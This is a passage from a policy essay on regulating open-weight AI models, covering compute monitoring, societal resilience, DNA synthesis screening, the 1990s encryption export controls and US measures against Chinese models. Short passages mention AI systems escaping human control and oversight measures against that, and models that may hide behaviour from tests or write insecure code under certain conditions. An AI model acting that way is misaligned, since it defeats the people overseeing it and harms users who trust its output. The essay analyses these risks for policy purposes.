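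People can also pool their machines. In networks such as Petals, each computer holds some of a model's layers and passes its results to the next. K3's weights would fill 59 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If every handover took 20 milliseconds, each token would take about 1.2 seconds and a 1,000-token answer about 20 minutes. That is too slow for a popular chatbot but tolerable for someone with one important question. No participant would use a noticeable amount of computing power.

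### Chips already sold, and privacy

New rules and new chip designs do little about hardware already in use. In May 2026 guidance quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), the Commerce Department told "bona fide" data-centre operators that, until further notice, they need not stop using advanced chips they already had. The November rule is stricter about large services to Chinese customers, but it can't add a location check to a chip that lacks the necessary technology. Old chips wear out and become uncompetitive for training the best models, but they will remain useful for running existing ones, which is what matters once weights are public.

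Supporters can point out that large-scale computing is still very concentrated. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, so the two governments acting together could supervise most of it. They would have to agree first, and most other countries' access to AI would then depend on that agreement.

Monitoring also puts innocent users' privacy at risk. A regulator that can read requests to a model may learn about people's illnesses, debts and politics, whereas tracking a few large training runs reveals little about anyone's private life. Many hospitals and banks choose open models so that they can keep such information on their own machines. If cloud checks become too intrusive, more users will move to private computers or foreign hosts, where regulators see less. Gomes makes a similar argument about restrictions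 on models.

A threshold based on scale avoids much of this problem. A rule might require identity checks only for customers who rent hundreds of chips, and allow inspection of their work only if there were other grounds for suspicion. It would miss small users, including some dangerous ones.

### Which harms need a lot of computing

Some harms that reach many people need little hardware. If a gaming card running a small model produced 500 tokens a second by working on many emails at once, it could write more than 170,000 scam emails a day at 250 tokens each. The scammers' main difficulty would be getting them past spam filters.

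Fake nude pictures are similar. If each takes five seconds, one card can make about 17,000 a day. A business that sells a million a day needs about 58 cards and will probably rent them, so duties on cloud companies could affect the business but not someone making the pictures at home.

The number of chips a government needs for surveillance depends on how much reasoning the model does about each message. Suppose a government wants to scan 50 short messages a day from each of 100 million people. If each message has 50 tokens and a chip can read 10,000 tokens a second, the government needs about 290 chips, which is well below the American threshold if they are H100s. If a larger model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about every message, at 1,000 tokens a second per chip, the government needs about 58,000 chips. Ord's argument works well in this second case, and chip controls might work too,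 provided the government can't make enough chips of its own.

Controlling computers is more likely to stop mass hacking than an attack on a single target. If one set of 18 chips can run 50 hacking agents based on K3, attacking 10,000 organisations at once with one agent each takes 3,600 chips, and a cloud company should notice a new customer who asks for that many. Attacking one hospital takes a small share of one set, which an attacker could rent under a false name. The attacker could also use GLM-5.3 on a machine at home.

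Someone who wants help with a pathogen may need only a few hundred long answers. At $10 each, those would cost a few thousand dollars, and the price will keep falling. A customer check might catch this person if they rented a machine and were already under suspicion, but a limit on the scale of computing would not.

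## The case for strengthening defences

Someone who gets virus-making instructions from an open model on a private computer still needs DNA, equipment and much laboratory practice. A hacker who runs GLM-5.3 at home still needs a target with an unrepaired flaw. Supporters of resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, want governments to concentrate on making these later steps harder. Repairing a flaw in a server blocks attacks that rely on it, regardless of which model the attacker used, who altered its weights or how long ago they were published.

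### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest framework for this approach. It divides the path from a model to the damage it causes into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has further effects. Chip controls, safeguards and staged releases act on the first two stages. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the damage from the last three, taking the first two as given.

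They call the three kinds of adaptation avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrate them with spear phishing. A spear phisher writes to a particular person, using details about their job or colleagues, to trick them into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. An open model can write thousands of such emails in fluent Danish or Korean.

Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. To reduce phishing, for example, a company can take its staff directory off its website so that criminals have fewer names to write to, and the police can prosecute enough phishers to deter others. Defence is meant to make phishing emails fail once they have been sent. The company can filter its mail, train its staff, and require a second employee to approve access to sensitive files, so that one stolen password isn't enough.

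Remedies limit the damage after an attack has succeeded. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests that insurance or a compensation scheme can return a victim's money. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that an arms manufacturer could keep false designs among the real ones so that a spy doesn't know which to trust.

None of these measures has to be very good, because their effects multiply. Suppose that without defences, criminals would send 10,000 emails and 4% would lead to break-ins, or 400 in total. Hiding addresses halves the number of emails, a filter stops nine-tenths of the rest, training halves the success rate, and the approval rule blocks three-quarters of the remaining attempts. That leaves two or three break-ins. Real attackers would do better, since an email written to get past the filter may also be more likely to fool the reader.

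Societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before, though often slowly. AI Resilience gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and drink-driving laws all helped, and several needed legislation. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. If a government took that long to respond to open models, the models it prepared for would no longer be in use.

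### Lengthening the buffer

Toner calls the time available for this work an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming, and it ends when that capability is widely available. A government can lengthen the buffer by helping people see the capability coming sooner or by delaying its spread.

Defenders could get more time to prepare through the limited delay that Toner favours for new releases, or through earlier forecasts of dangerous capabilities. AI companies already run uplift trials, which test how much better people do at a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for it, when a model helps them. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, a reliable forecast six months before the closed model appears would give defenders ten months to prepare instead of four, without restricting anyone. But a treasury may be reluctant to pay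 for protection against something no model can yet do, and some forecasts will be wrong.

In 2025, Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Her evidence included OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with this.

She wants governments to use such periods for large projects. They could help power grid and water system operators rework their security, get the newest AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. She offers the list as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

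### Why governments put it off

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, base their optimism on the history of computer security. Worms spread across the early internet and did billions of dollars of damage, and for a time teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

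They also point to fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs until it fails. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to the software they were testing. The comparison is encouraging, but a fuzzer mostly finds crashes, and a skilled person then has to work out how to turn a crash into a break-in. A model that can do both removes some of the delay that used to protect slow defenders.

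Kapoor and Narayanan think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk during the change, because many of them are poorly defended now.

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the neglect mainly to politics. Resilience requires a legislature to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local bodies to change how they work. In the United States, they argue, decades of extra procedures and opportunities to block decisions have left the government bad at this. Restricting AI companies is easier because the president can sometimes do it alone, and it is satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, they could point to a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination on cyber risks, but no action.

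Governments can also cut funding for defences. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* described how the administration was reviving biosecurity work after cutting the departments responsible for it.

### What the law can require

Organisations take some precautions without any law, since nobody wants to be hacked, but hospitals and software companies will probably do too little on their own. A hospital that skips an update saves its own time and money, while much of the damage from a break-in falls on its patients. A software company that sells a carelessly made product may never pay for its customers' losses.

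One remedy is a deadline for repairing known flaws. In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting, normally within two weeks for newly discovered ones. The order doesn't bind private hospitals or power companies, but a legislature could give them a similar deadline.

Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program with a flaw, and attackers need five days to build an attack by studying the published repair. If the organisations install the repair at a steady rate over 60 days, they spend a combined total of about 250,000 days exposed to the attack. A deadline that made them all finish within 14 days, still at a steady rate, would cut the total to about 29,000. But if better models let attackers build the attack in one day, the total under the same deadline would rise to about 60,000.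 A deadline that was strict enough for human attackers may therefore be too long for AI-assisted ones.

Some organisations can't meet a short deadline, for example because an old hospital scanner runs only on old software. The supplier is often better placed to help, and making a few thousand suppliers ship safer products is easier than teaching every customer to configure a firewall. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of most software and connected devices to provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Its main duties were set to begin in December 2027.

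Legal duties also depend on which organisations the law covers. *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026) reports that American biotechnology has no critical-infrastructure designation of its own, and that a bipartisan group has introduced a bill directing CISA to strengthen the sector's protection. A break-in at a biotechnology company could expose genetic data or disrupt the manufacture of medicines.

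A duty to strengthen defences may produce only paperwork if it comes without funding. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission offered schools and libraries $200 million over three years for cybersecurity, and applicants asked for $3.7 billion. Hospitals have to choose between spending on security staff and spending on nurses. Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals and small businesses to get AI-assisted red-teaming, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws. A shared public team could do this work for hundreds of schools that can't afford their own team.

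Incident reporting helps because a report from one victim can help protect others. Under the EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, organisations in essential sectors must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. If a hospital in Lyon reports a new kind of attack on Monday, a hospital in Porto can look for it on Tuesday. Bernardi and colleagues want reporting systems for AI as well, but they acknowledge that AI's part in an incident is often indirect. A phishing victim, for example, can report the email without knowing whether a model wrote it.

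Governments can also help defenders get the best models before attackers have anything equivalent. Bernardi and colleagues suggest paying AI companies to provide this access, so that defenders can use a leading model to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with a freely available one. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants already support defenders, but Kapoor and Narayanan think such programmes are not enough on their own. Early access helps a large software company much more than a rural hospital with one technician.

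Regulators can sometimes strengthen defences by removing an obstacle they created. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how these controls can get in the way when American companies test whether their models could help make a biological weapon. If an American tester shares certain results with a Canadian colleague in the same office, this may legally count as an export to Canada. A licence can take a month or more, but companies try to finish their tests within weeks, so they may exclude foreign experts or test less thoroughly. The paper proposes clear guidance and a narrow exemption for approved testers.

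### How companies screen DNA orders

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it. A company that screens orders compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and verifies who the customer is. If the sequence matches something dangerous, staff ask why the customer needs it and whether the customer is entitled to have it, and they can refuse or report the order.

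Some customers pass the DNA on to others. Under the US health department's guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, sellers should verify that every recipient of a sequence of concern has a legitimate reason to have it, and everyone involved should keep records of the transfer.

An attacker can run an open model on a computer no one is watching, but loses anonymity when ordering synthetic DNA, because the supplier needs a delivery address. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes alarming cases that preceded screening, including one in 2006 in which a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without proper vetting. Screening began as a voluntary practice after these cases. Large companies formed a consortium with common standards, but smaller ones were less consistent, which helps a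 buyer who keeps trying suppliers until one accepts the order.

On 5 November 2026, the United States tightened its rules for buying synthetic DNA. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy from certified suppliers. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that also works on biological threats.) The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a DNA sequence) and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, whereas the previous framework let suppliers vouch for themselves. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

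It also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against the whole institution.

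But the policy doesn't bind laboratories that use only private money, or companies that sell only to them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays several other criticisms that scientists made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that someone could split an order into short pieces and spread them among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules don't cover machines already in laboratories, since makers may offer to replace them but don't have to. People can also alter a pathogen's DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money to do all this work on time.

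Congress could close the largest gap. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every gene synthesis supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and mock attacks, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Major American suppliers have endorsed such legislation, partly because companies that screen now compete with others that avoid the expense. The House has its own version. Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them, and NTI wants the next Congress to enact a combined bill early in its term.

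Europe is further behind in passing a law but may end up with a broader one. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. National authorities would audit these businesses, and fines could reach 5% of global annual revenue. Health ministers held only a first policy debate on the proposal in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

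Britain has relied on voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening since October 2024. Suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. For some organisms, the customer must also show legal authorisation. A supplier that ignores the guidance faces no penalty comparable to the loss of federal funding that an American researcher risks.

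Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases. They think an American screening law could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers. China has no national screening rule, though large Chinese companies such as BGI have joined the voluntary consortium.

Partial screening is less protective than the share of suppliers covered would imply. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If 80% screened, and nine in ten of those recognised a dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to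 keep outsiders from learning which suppliers are lax.

Better design tools create another problem because they can design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence, which software may miss if it looks only for close matches to a list. An international team has found and helped repair weaknesses of this kind, which is one reason Bloomfield and colleagues object to rules that keep foreign experts out. Google DeepMind has shown that a design tool can mark its proteins with a hidden pattern without spoiling them, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. The pattern could help a supplier recognise AI-designed orders, but it won't catch designs from a tool that adds no mark, and anyone who holds a tool's code and weights may be able to switch the marking off.

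### If an outbreak starts anyway

Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic began in nature or in a laboratory. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines disease monitoring, identifying the attacker, and emergency response into a single strategy, since an attacker who expects to be caught and to do little damage has less reason to try.

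Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, finding an outbreak twelve days sooner leaves health workers with an eighth as many people to isolate and trace. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can test sewage for pathogens, which doesn't depend on anyone seeing a doctor.

Medical countermeasures are slower. A company has little reason to develop a drug for a virus that may never appear, so a government usually has to fund the work or promise to buy the result. Toner favours factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine, and treatments that don't depend on knowing the virus in advance, such as antivirals that work against whole families of viruses. A good mask is simpler technology and works from the first day of an outbreak, even against a virus nobody has identified.

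### The cost, and who adapts last

Defending every potential target costs far more than attacking one of them. If 50,000 hospitals, schools and local authorities each spent an extra $100,000 a year on security, the total would be $5 billion a year, while an attacker with an open model might spend a few hundred dollars.

But that bill should be compared with the damage the spending prevents, not with the attacker's budget. If attacks cost those organisations $20 billion a year and the spending prevented half the damage, it would save twice what it cost. Some defences are also very cheap per person protected, because a software maker can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of customers. The money isn't wasted if AI turns out to be less dangerous than feared, since ordinary criminals exploit the same flaws.

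The objection that poor institutions adapt last is harder to answer. A bank can have a new defence running within days, but a village school may not learn of the threat until it has lost its records. As banks improve, some attackers will move on to schools, so average security could rise while the weakest organisations suffer more attacks. Safer products and shared services reduce this problem because they leave each school with less to do itself. Bernardi and colleagues accept that adaptation depends on institutions with enough money and skill, and that AI may create problems faster than those institutions can respond. For poorer countries, Bernardi and colleagues offer little more than a call for international cooperation.

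### When there is no time to adapt

Amodei's worry that a virus could spread before anyone can vaccinate a population also applies here. Resilience works by learning from early failures, which is acceptable with phishing but terrible with a pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues recognise that some harms may become permanent if they go unchecked even briefly. Screening and stockpiles help in such cases only if they are ready beforehand.

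Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent enormous damage. She also acknowledges that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking. There would then be no release to delay and perhaps no warning. She says she wouldn't much like our chances if several threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She still thinks using the available time well is a better plan than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

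Her larger concession is that her argument concerns people who misuse AI, and she doesn't claim that it covers AI systems that escape human control. Bernardi and colleagues try to extend adaptation to such systems. They suggest limiting automated decisions where the stakes are high, requiring human approval, auditing decisions before anyone acts on them, and protecting employees who report problems. A hospital or an army could adopt these rules whichever model it used.

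Some ordinary defences would also help, since neither a rogue model nor a human attacker can exploit a flaw that has been repaired. But human approval protects a hospital only if the person approving can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues warn that people may eventually need other AI systems to check work they can no longer follow. Toner is much less hopeful about adapting to that situation, because people have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than they are.

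## Can the law restrict a file that is already public? Encryption software and Chinese model weights

Capable open models are only a few years old, so arguments about what regulators can do with public weights are mostly predictions. The record of regulating encryption software is much longer. In the 1990s, the US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, although anyone with a modem could already copy it.

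Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try possible keys one by one, but each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible keys. In the 1990s, a university could search all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in days, but nobody can search the roughly 3 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys.

The United States put encryption products on its Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles. Americans could use any encryption at home, but they needed a State Department licence to export strong encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the licences.

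### PGP gets out

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email and files. A friend uploaded it to American bulletin boards and the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason.

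The investigation did not affect the copies already in circulation. By September 1992 volunteers in Europe and New Zealand had helped write a stronger version, which they released from outside the United States. The rules also did not cover printed books, so in 1997 the company that then made PGP exported its source code, the human-readable form of the program, on paper. More than 70 European volunteers spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages, and after that anyone could copy the result for free.

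### Weak browsers and the Clipper chip

Companies got export permission more easily if they weakened their products. Netscape offered its browser in two editions, one with 128-bit keys for North America and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the key to a message from the export edition in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger machines. The same machines would have needed more than 1,400 years to try every 56-bit key. In 1997 the government began allowing mass-market exports with 56-bit keys, but only by companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys.

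Officials also wanted strong encryption that they could open. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for encrypted telephones. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with a court order could combine the halves to listen to calls. Nobody had to use the chip, but officials hoped that federal purchases would make it the standard.

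In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could block the government's access by guessing a 16-bit checksum, which took less than an hour. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and the administration had given up on the chip by 1996.

### What the courts held

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal district judge in California, held in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In December she held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because they required people to get permission before speaking and lacked proper safeguards. She ruled the same way in August 1997, after the Commerce Department took over licensing.

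A panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The majority held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive. It found the rules invalid because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and provided no court review. It stressed that it was not deciding whether all software is speech.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they could, and the case returned to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat.

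Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed book chapter containing such code but needed a licence for the electronic version. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code mainly does things rather than expresses ideas. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back so the judge could consider the new, looser ones. Its holding on source code remains the law in the circuit's four states.

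One American appeal court held the encryption controls unconstitutional, but its ruling stood for less than five months. People sometimes cite these cases as proof that American courts abolished the controls, which overstates what the courts did.

### Why the government gave way

Foreign competition did more damage to the controls. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than 18 months earlier. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. One of the researchers worked for Network Associates, which then owned PGP and had an interest in looser rules. The count also doesn't show how many people used the products. But a foreign buyer, such as a bank in Madrid, needed only one good product and could buy it from Britain or Germany.

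Under rules that took effect on 14 January 2000, American companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single review, except to seven embargoed countries. Anyone could post public source code online after notifying the government. Posting it where someone in an embargoed country might download it did not count as knowingly exporting it there.

### What the controls achieved

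The controls stopped almost nobody who was determined to have strong encryption. It is harder to say whether they delayed its use by everyone else, but American wiretap records give some idea. In 2000, the first year for which the federal courts published figures, police encountered encryption in 22 of about 1,200 wiretaps and still got the text in all 22. The first reported cases of encryption defeating a wiretap came in 2012, when there were four. By 2019 there were more than 400 a year. These figures probably understate the problem, because police may not apply for a wiretap they expect to be useless.

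PGP had been public for 21 years by 2012. Most criminals, like most other people, had never bothered with it, and it was hard to use. In a 1999 experiment by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar, only four of 12 people correctly signed and encrypted an email with PGP within 90 minutes. Far more people began using encryption when companies such as Apple and WhatsApp encrypted messages by default.

Export controls explain some of the delay. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 1996 that they had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. It found that they had also made strong products scarcer in the United States, because many companies preferred to sell one version everywhere. But default encryption of messages became common more than a decade after the controls ended, so clumsy software and lack of interest must explain much of the delay.

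Some of the harm from the export limits also came later. Many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys because nobody had removed the code. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker between a browser and a website trick them into using a 512-bit RSA key, the longest the export rules had allowed. RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys described above to give the same security. Breaking a 512-bit key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates were initially vulnerable.

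Two months later, researchers disclosed Logjam, an attack on a different export-grade method. After a week of preparation, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute. The victims could have included Americans, whom the export rules were supposed to protect.

### Where investigators turned instead

Police and intelligence agencies found other ways to read encrypted data. In 1999 the FBI couldn't read a PGP file on the computer of Nicodemo Scarfo Jr., a suspect in a gambling and loan-sharking case. Agents obtained a court order, secretly installed a device that recorded his keystrokes, and got the password. In 2016 the FBI paid outside hackers to open an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers.

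Encryption also leaves metadata exposed, such as who contacted whom and when. Service providers often hold readable copies of messages in backups. The FBI secretly ran ANOM, an encrypted phone service that criminals in many countries bought. When police ended the operation in June 2021, they had made more than 800 arrests.

These methods suggest that investigators could pursue a criminal who runs an open model at home by seizing the computer, looking for saved conversations, and tracing the payments and accounts used in the crime. But this work takes weeks or months and usually starts with a suspect. It suits fraud and extortion much better than an epidemic, where catching the culprit afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

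### Published weights in export law

American export law has treated published weights much as it has treated published encryption code since 2000. In January 2025 the Commerce Department placed an export control on closed models' weights, which it has since dropped, but the control exempted any weights that a developer had published. According to Gomes, lawyers and analysts soon called this exemption a loophole, and no one has found a workable way to close it. The exemption also gave developers an odd incentive to publish their weights, since they could then avoid applying for a licence.

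Removing the exclusion would not have helped much. According to an analysis in Just Security, export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse, and would defeat the purpose of open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads the models. Controls would also not affect models published by developers in Hangzhou or Beijing. Khawam thinks export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

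### The proposals against Chinese models

Chinese weights raise the opposite problem from PGP, because the file is coming into the United States. To restrict it, a government has to control what Americans download, use or host.

Senator Josh Hawley made the broadest proposal, a January 2025 bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. It has not become law. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, officials considered narrower ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, such as limits on government purchasing and security warnings. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress that September.

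| Measure | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List | Companies that supply those firms with American technology | An interagency panel approved it, but the administration was holding off in June, and no listing had followed by mid-October |
| Homeland Security order against DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies and those who sell to them | Issued in October |
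| China FIREWALL Act | All federal agencies, and companies selling them software built on a restricted model | A bill, introduced on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department and its suppliers | A proposal in a bill still before Congress |
| General ban on use or hosting by American companies | All American businesses | Not adopted |

The Entity List restricts what people may supply to a listed company, but it doesn't by itself stop anyone from downloading a file that the company has published. Z.AI is already on the list under its Chinese name, Zhipu, yet GLM-5.3 has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. The government held off on listing DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

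A ban on private use would need a different legal power. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky under rules on technology from foreign adversaries. Those rules rest largely on an emergency-powers law that does not let the president restrict imports of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A company that wanted to keep using Qwen could argue that model weights are informational materials too. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law.

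The measures that have got furthest concern government purchasing. Farrell (2026) explains in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* that Homeland Security's order requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including other companies' services built on them. The department relied on a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. The two proposals in Congress would cover more developers. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, expects such rules to also affect private business, because a company that sells to the government may stop using Chinese models altogether.

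Federal purchases failed to make Clipper popular, but the government can discourage the use of a product through its purchasing more easily than it can create demand for one. A software company that earns a fifth of its revenue from federal agencies might drop Qwen from its whole product rather than maintain a separate version for them. In the 1990s, companies' reluctance to maintain two versions made strong encryption scarcer inside the United States.

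Inspectors would still have to recognise the models. The Senate proposal covers "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a restricted one by further training, merging, compression or distillation. If someone has lightly retrained Qwen and renamed it, an inspector with both files can compare the weights and will usually find them very similar. But if an American developer distilled Qwen by training its own model on Qwen's answers, there would be no shared weights to compare. The inspector would need the training records, and the developer might not know where all its data came from.

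### Would a ban affect the people who misuse models?

Amodei objected in the July statement on Anthropic's website that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". An investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China provides a test of this claim. It describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

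The committees present this as a warning to American companies, but it mostly supports Amodei. A rule against using DeepSeek at Airbnb would not have protected a bank in Seoul. A ban on hosting might have helped if the attacker had rented access from an American cloud company, but someone who can break into banks can probably find another host. A ban would also have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in to its own systems.

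A ban on hosting could even make misuse harder to detect. In an invented example, 100 criminals use a Chinese model, 60 of them through American hosts. After a ban, 45 of those 60 switch to foreign hosts, their own machines or an American open model that is nearly as good, and the other 15 stop. A rule requiring the hosts to watch for abuse might have caught 20 of the 60, and the police would have had their account records.

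Amodei's objection is much weaker when legitimate businesses are the likely victims. The committees found that American companies use Chinese models widely. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and inventory among the uses at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees worry that these models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. If a model wrote insecure code under certain conditions, the companies that trusted it would suffer, and most of them would obey a ban.

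However, the evidence for this danger has to be about the weights themselves. Homeland Security warned that DeepSeek's technology could track users and send sensitive data to China. That is a serious concern about DeepSeek's own app, but it applies much less to weights that an agency runs on its own computers without a connection to China, since a file of numbers can't send anything by itself. The software that runs the weights could send data, but an agency can inspect that software.

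Testing might be a less burdensome way to deal with the remaining risk. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. It also wants common testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. Three days is too short to find a well-hidden flaw, but an assessment would warn users about obvious ones before they had built much on the model.

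The House committees also compare Chinese models with the Huawei equipment that small American phone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to replace it. A restriction could reduce that kind of dependence, whether or not it prevented any misuse, but companies would pay more or get worse models in the meantime. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open weights, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

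Another aim is to punish Chinese developers for taking abilities from American models. Stout points out that the government has complained about fraudulent access and smuggled chips rather than open weights. A ban on free downloads would directly cost those developers little revenue, although losing American customers for their paid services would hurt them more.

The order against DeepSeek has also caused diplomatic friction. China's commerce ministry called it discriminatory and demanded that Washington revoke it, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson also asked Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. Any agreement to test models before release would probably have to come from such talks, so a ban that does little to prevent misuse could make that more useful agreement harder to reach.

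### Are weights speech?

An American restriction on publishing or downloading weights would almost certainly be challenged in court. If weights count as speech, judges would ask the government for a stronger justification, and if a law required permission before publication, they would look closely at how officials gave or refused it.

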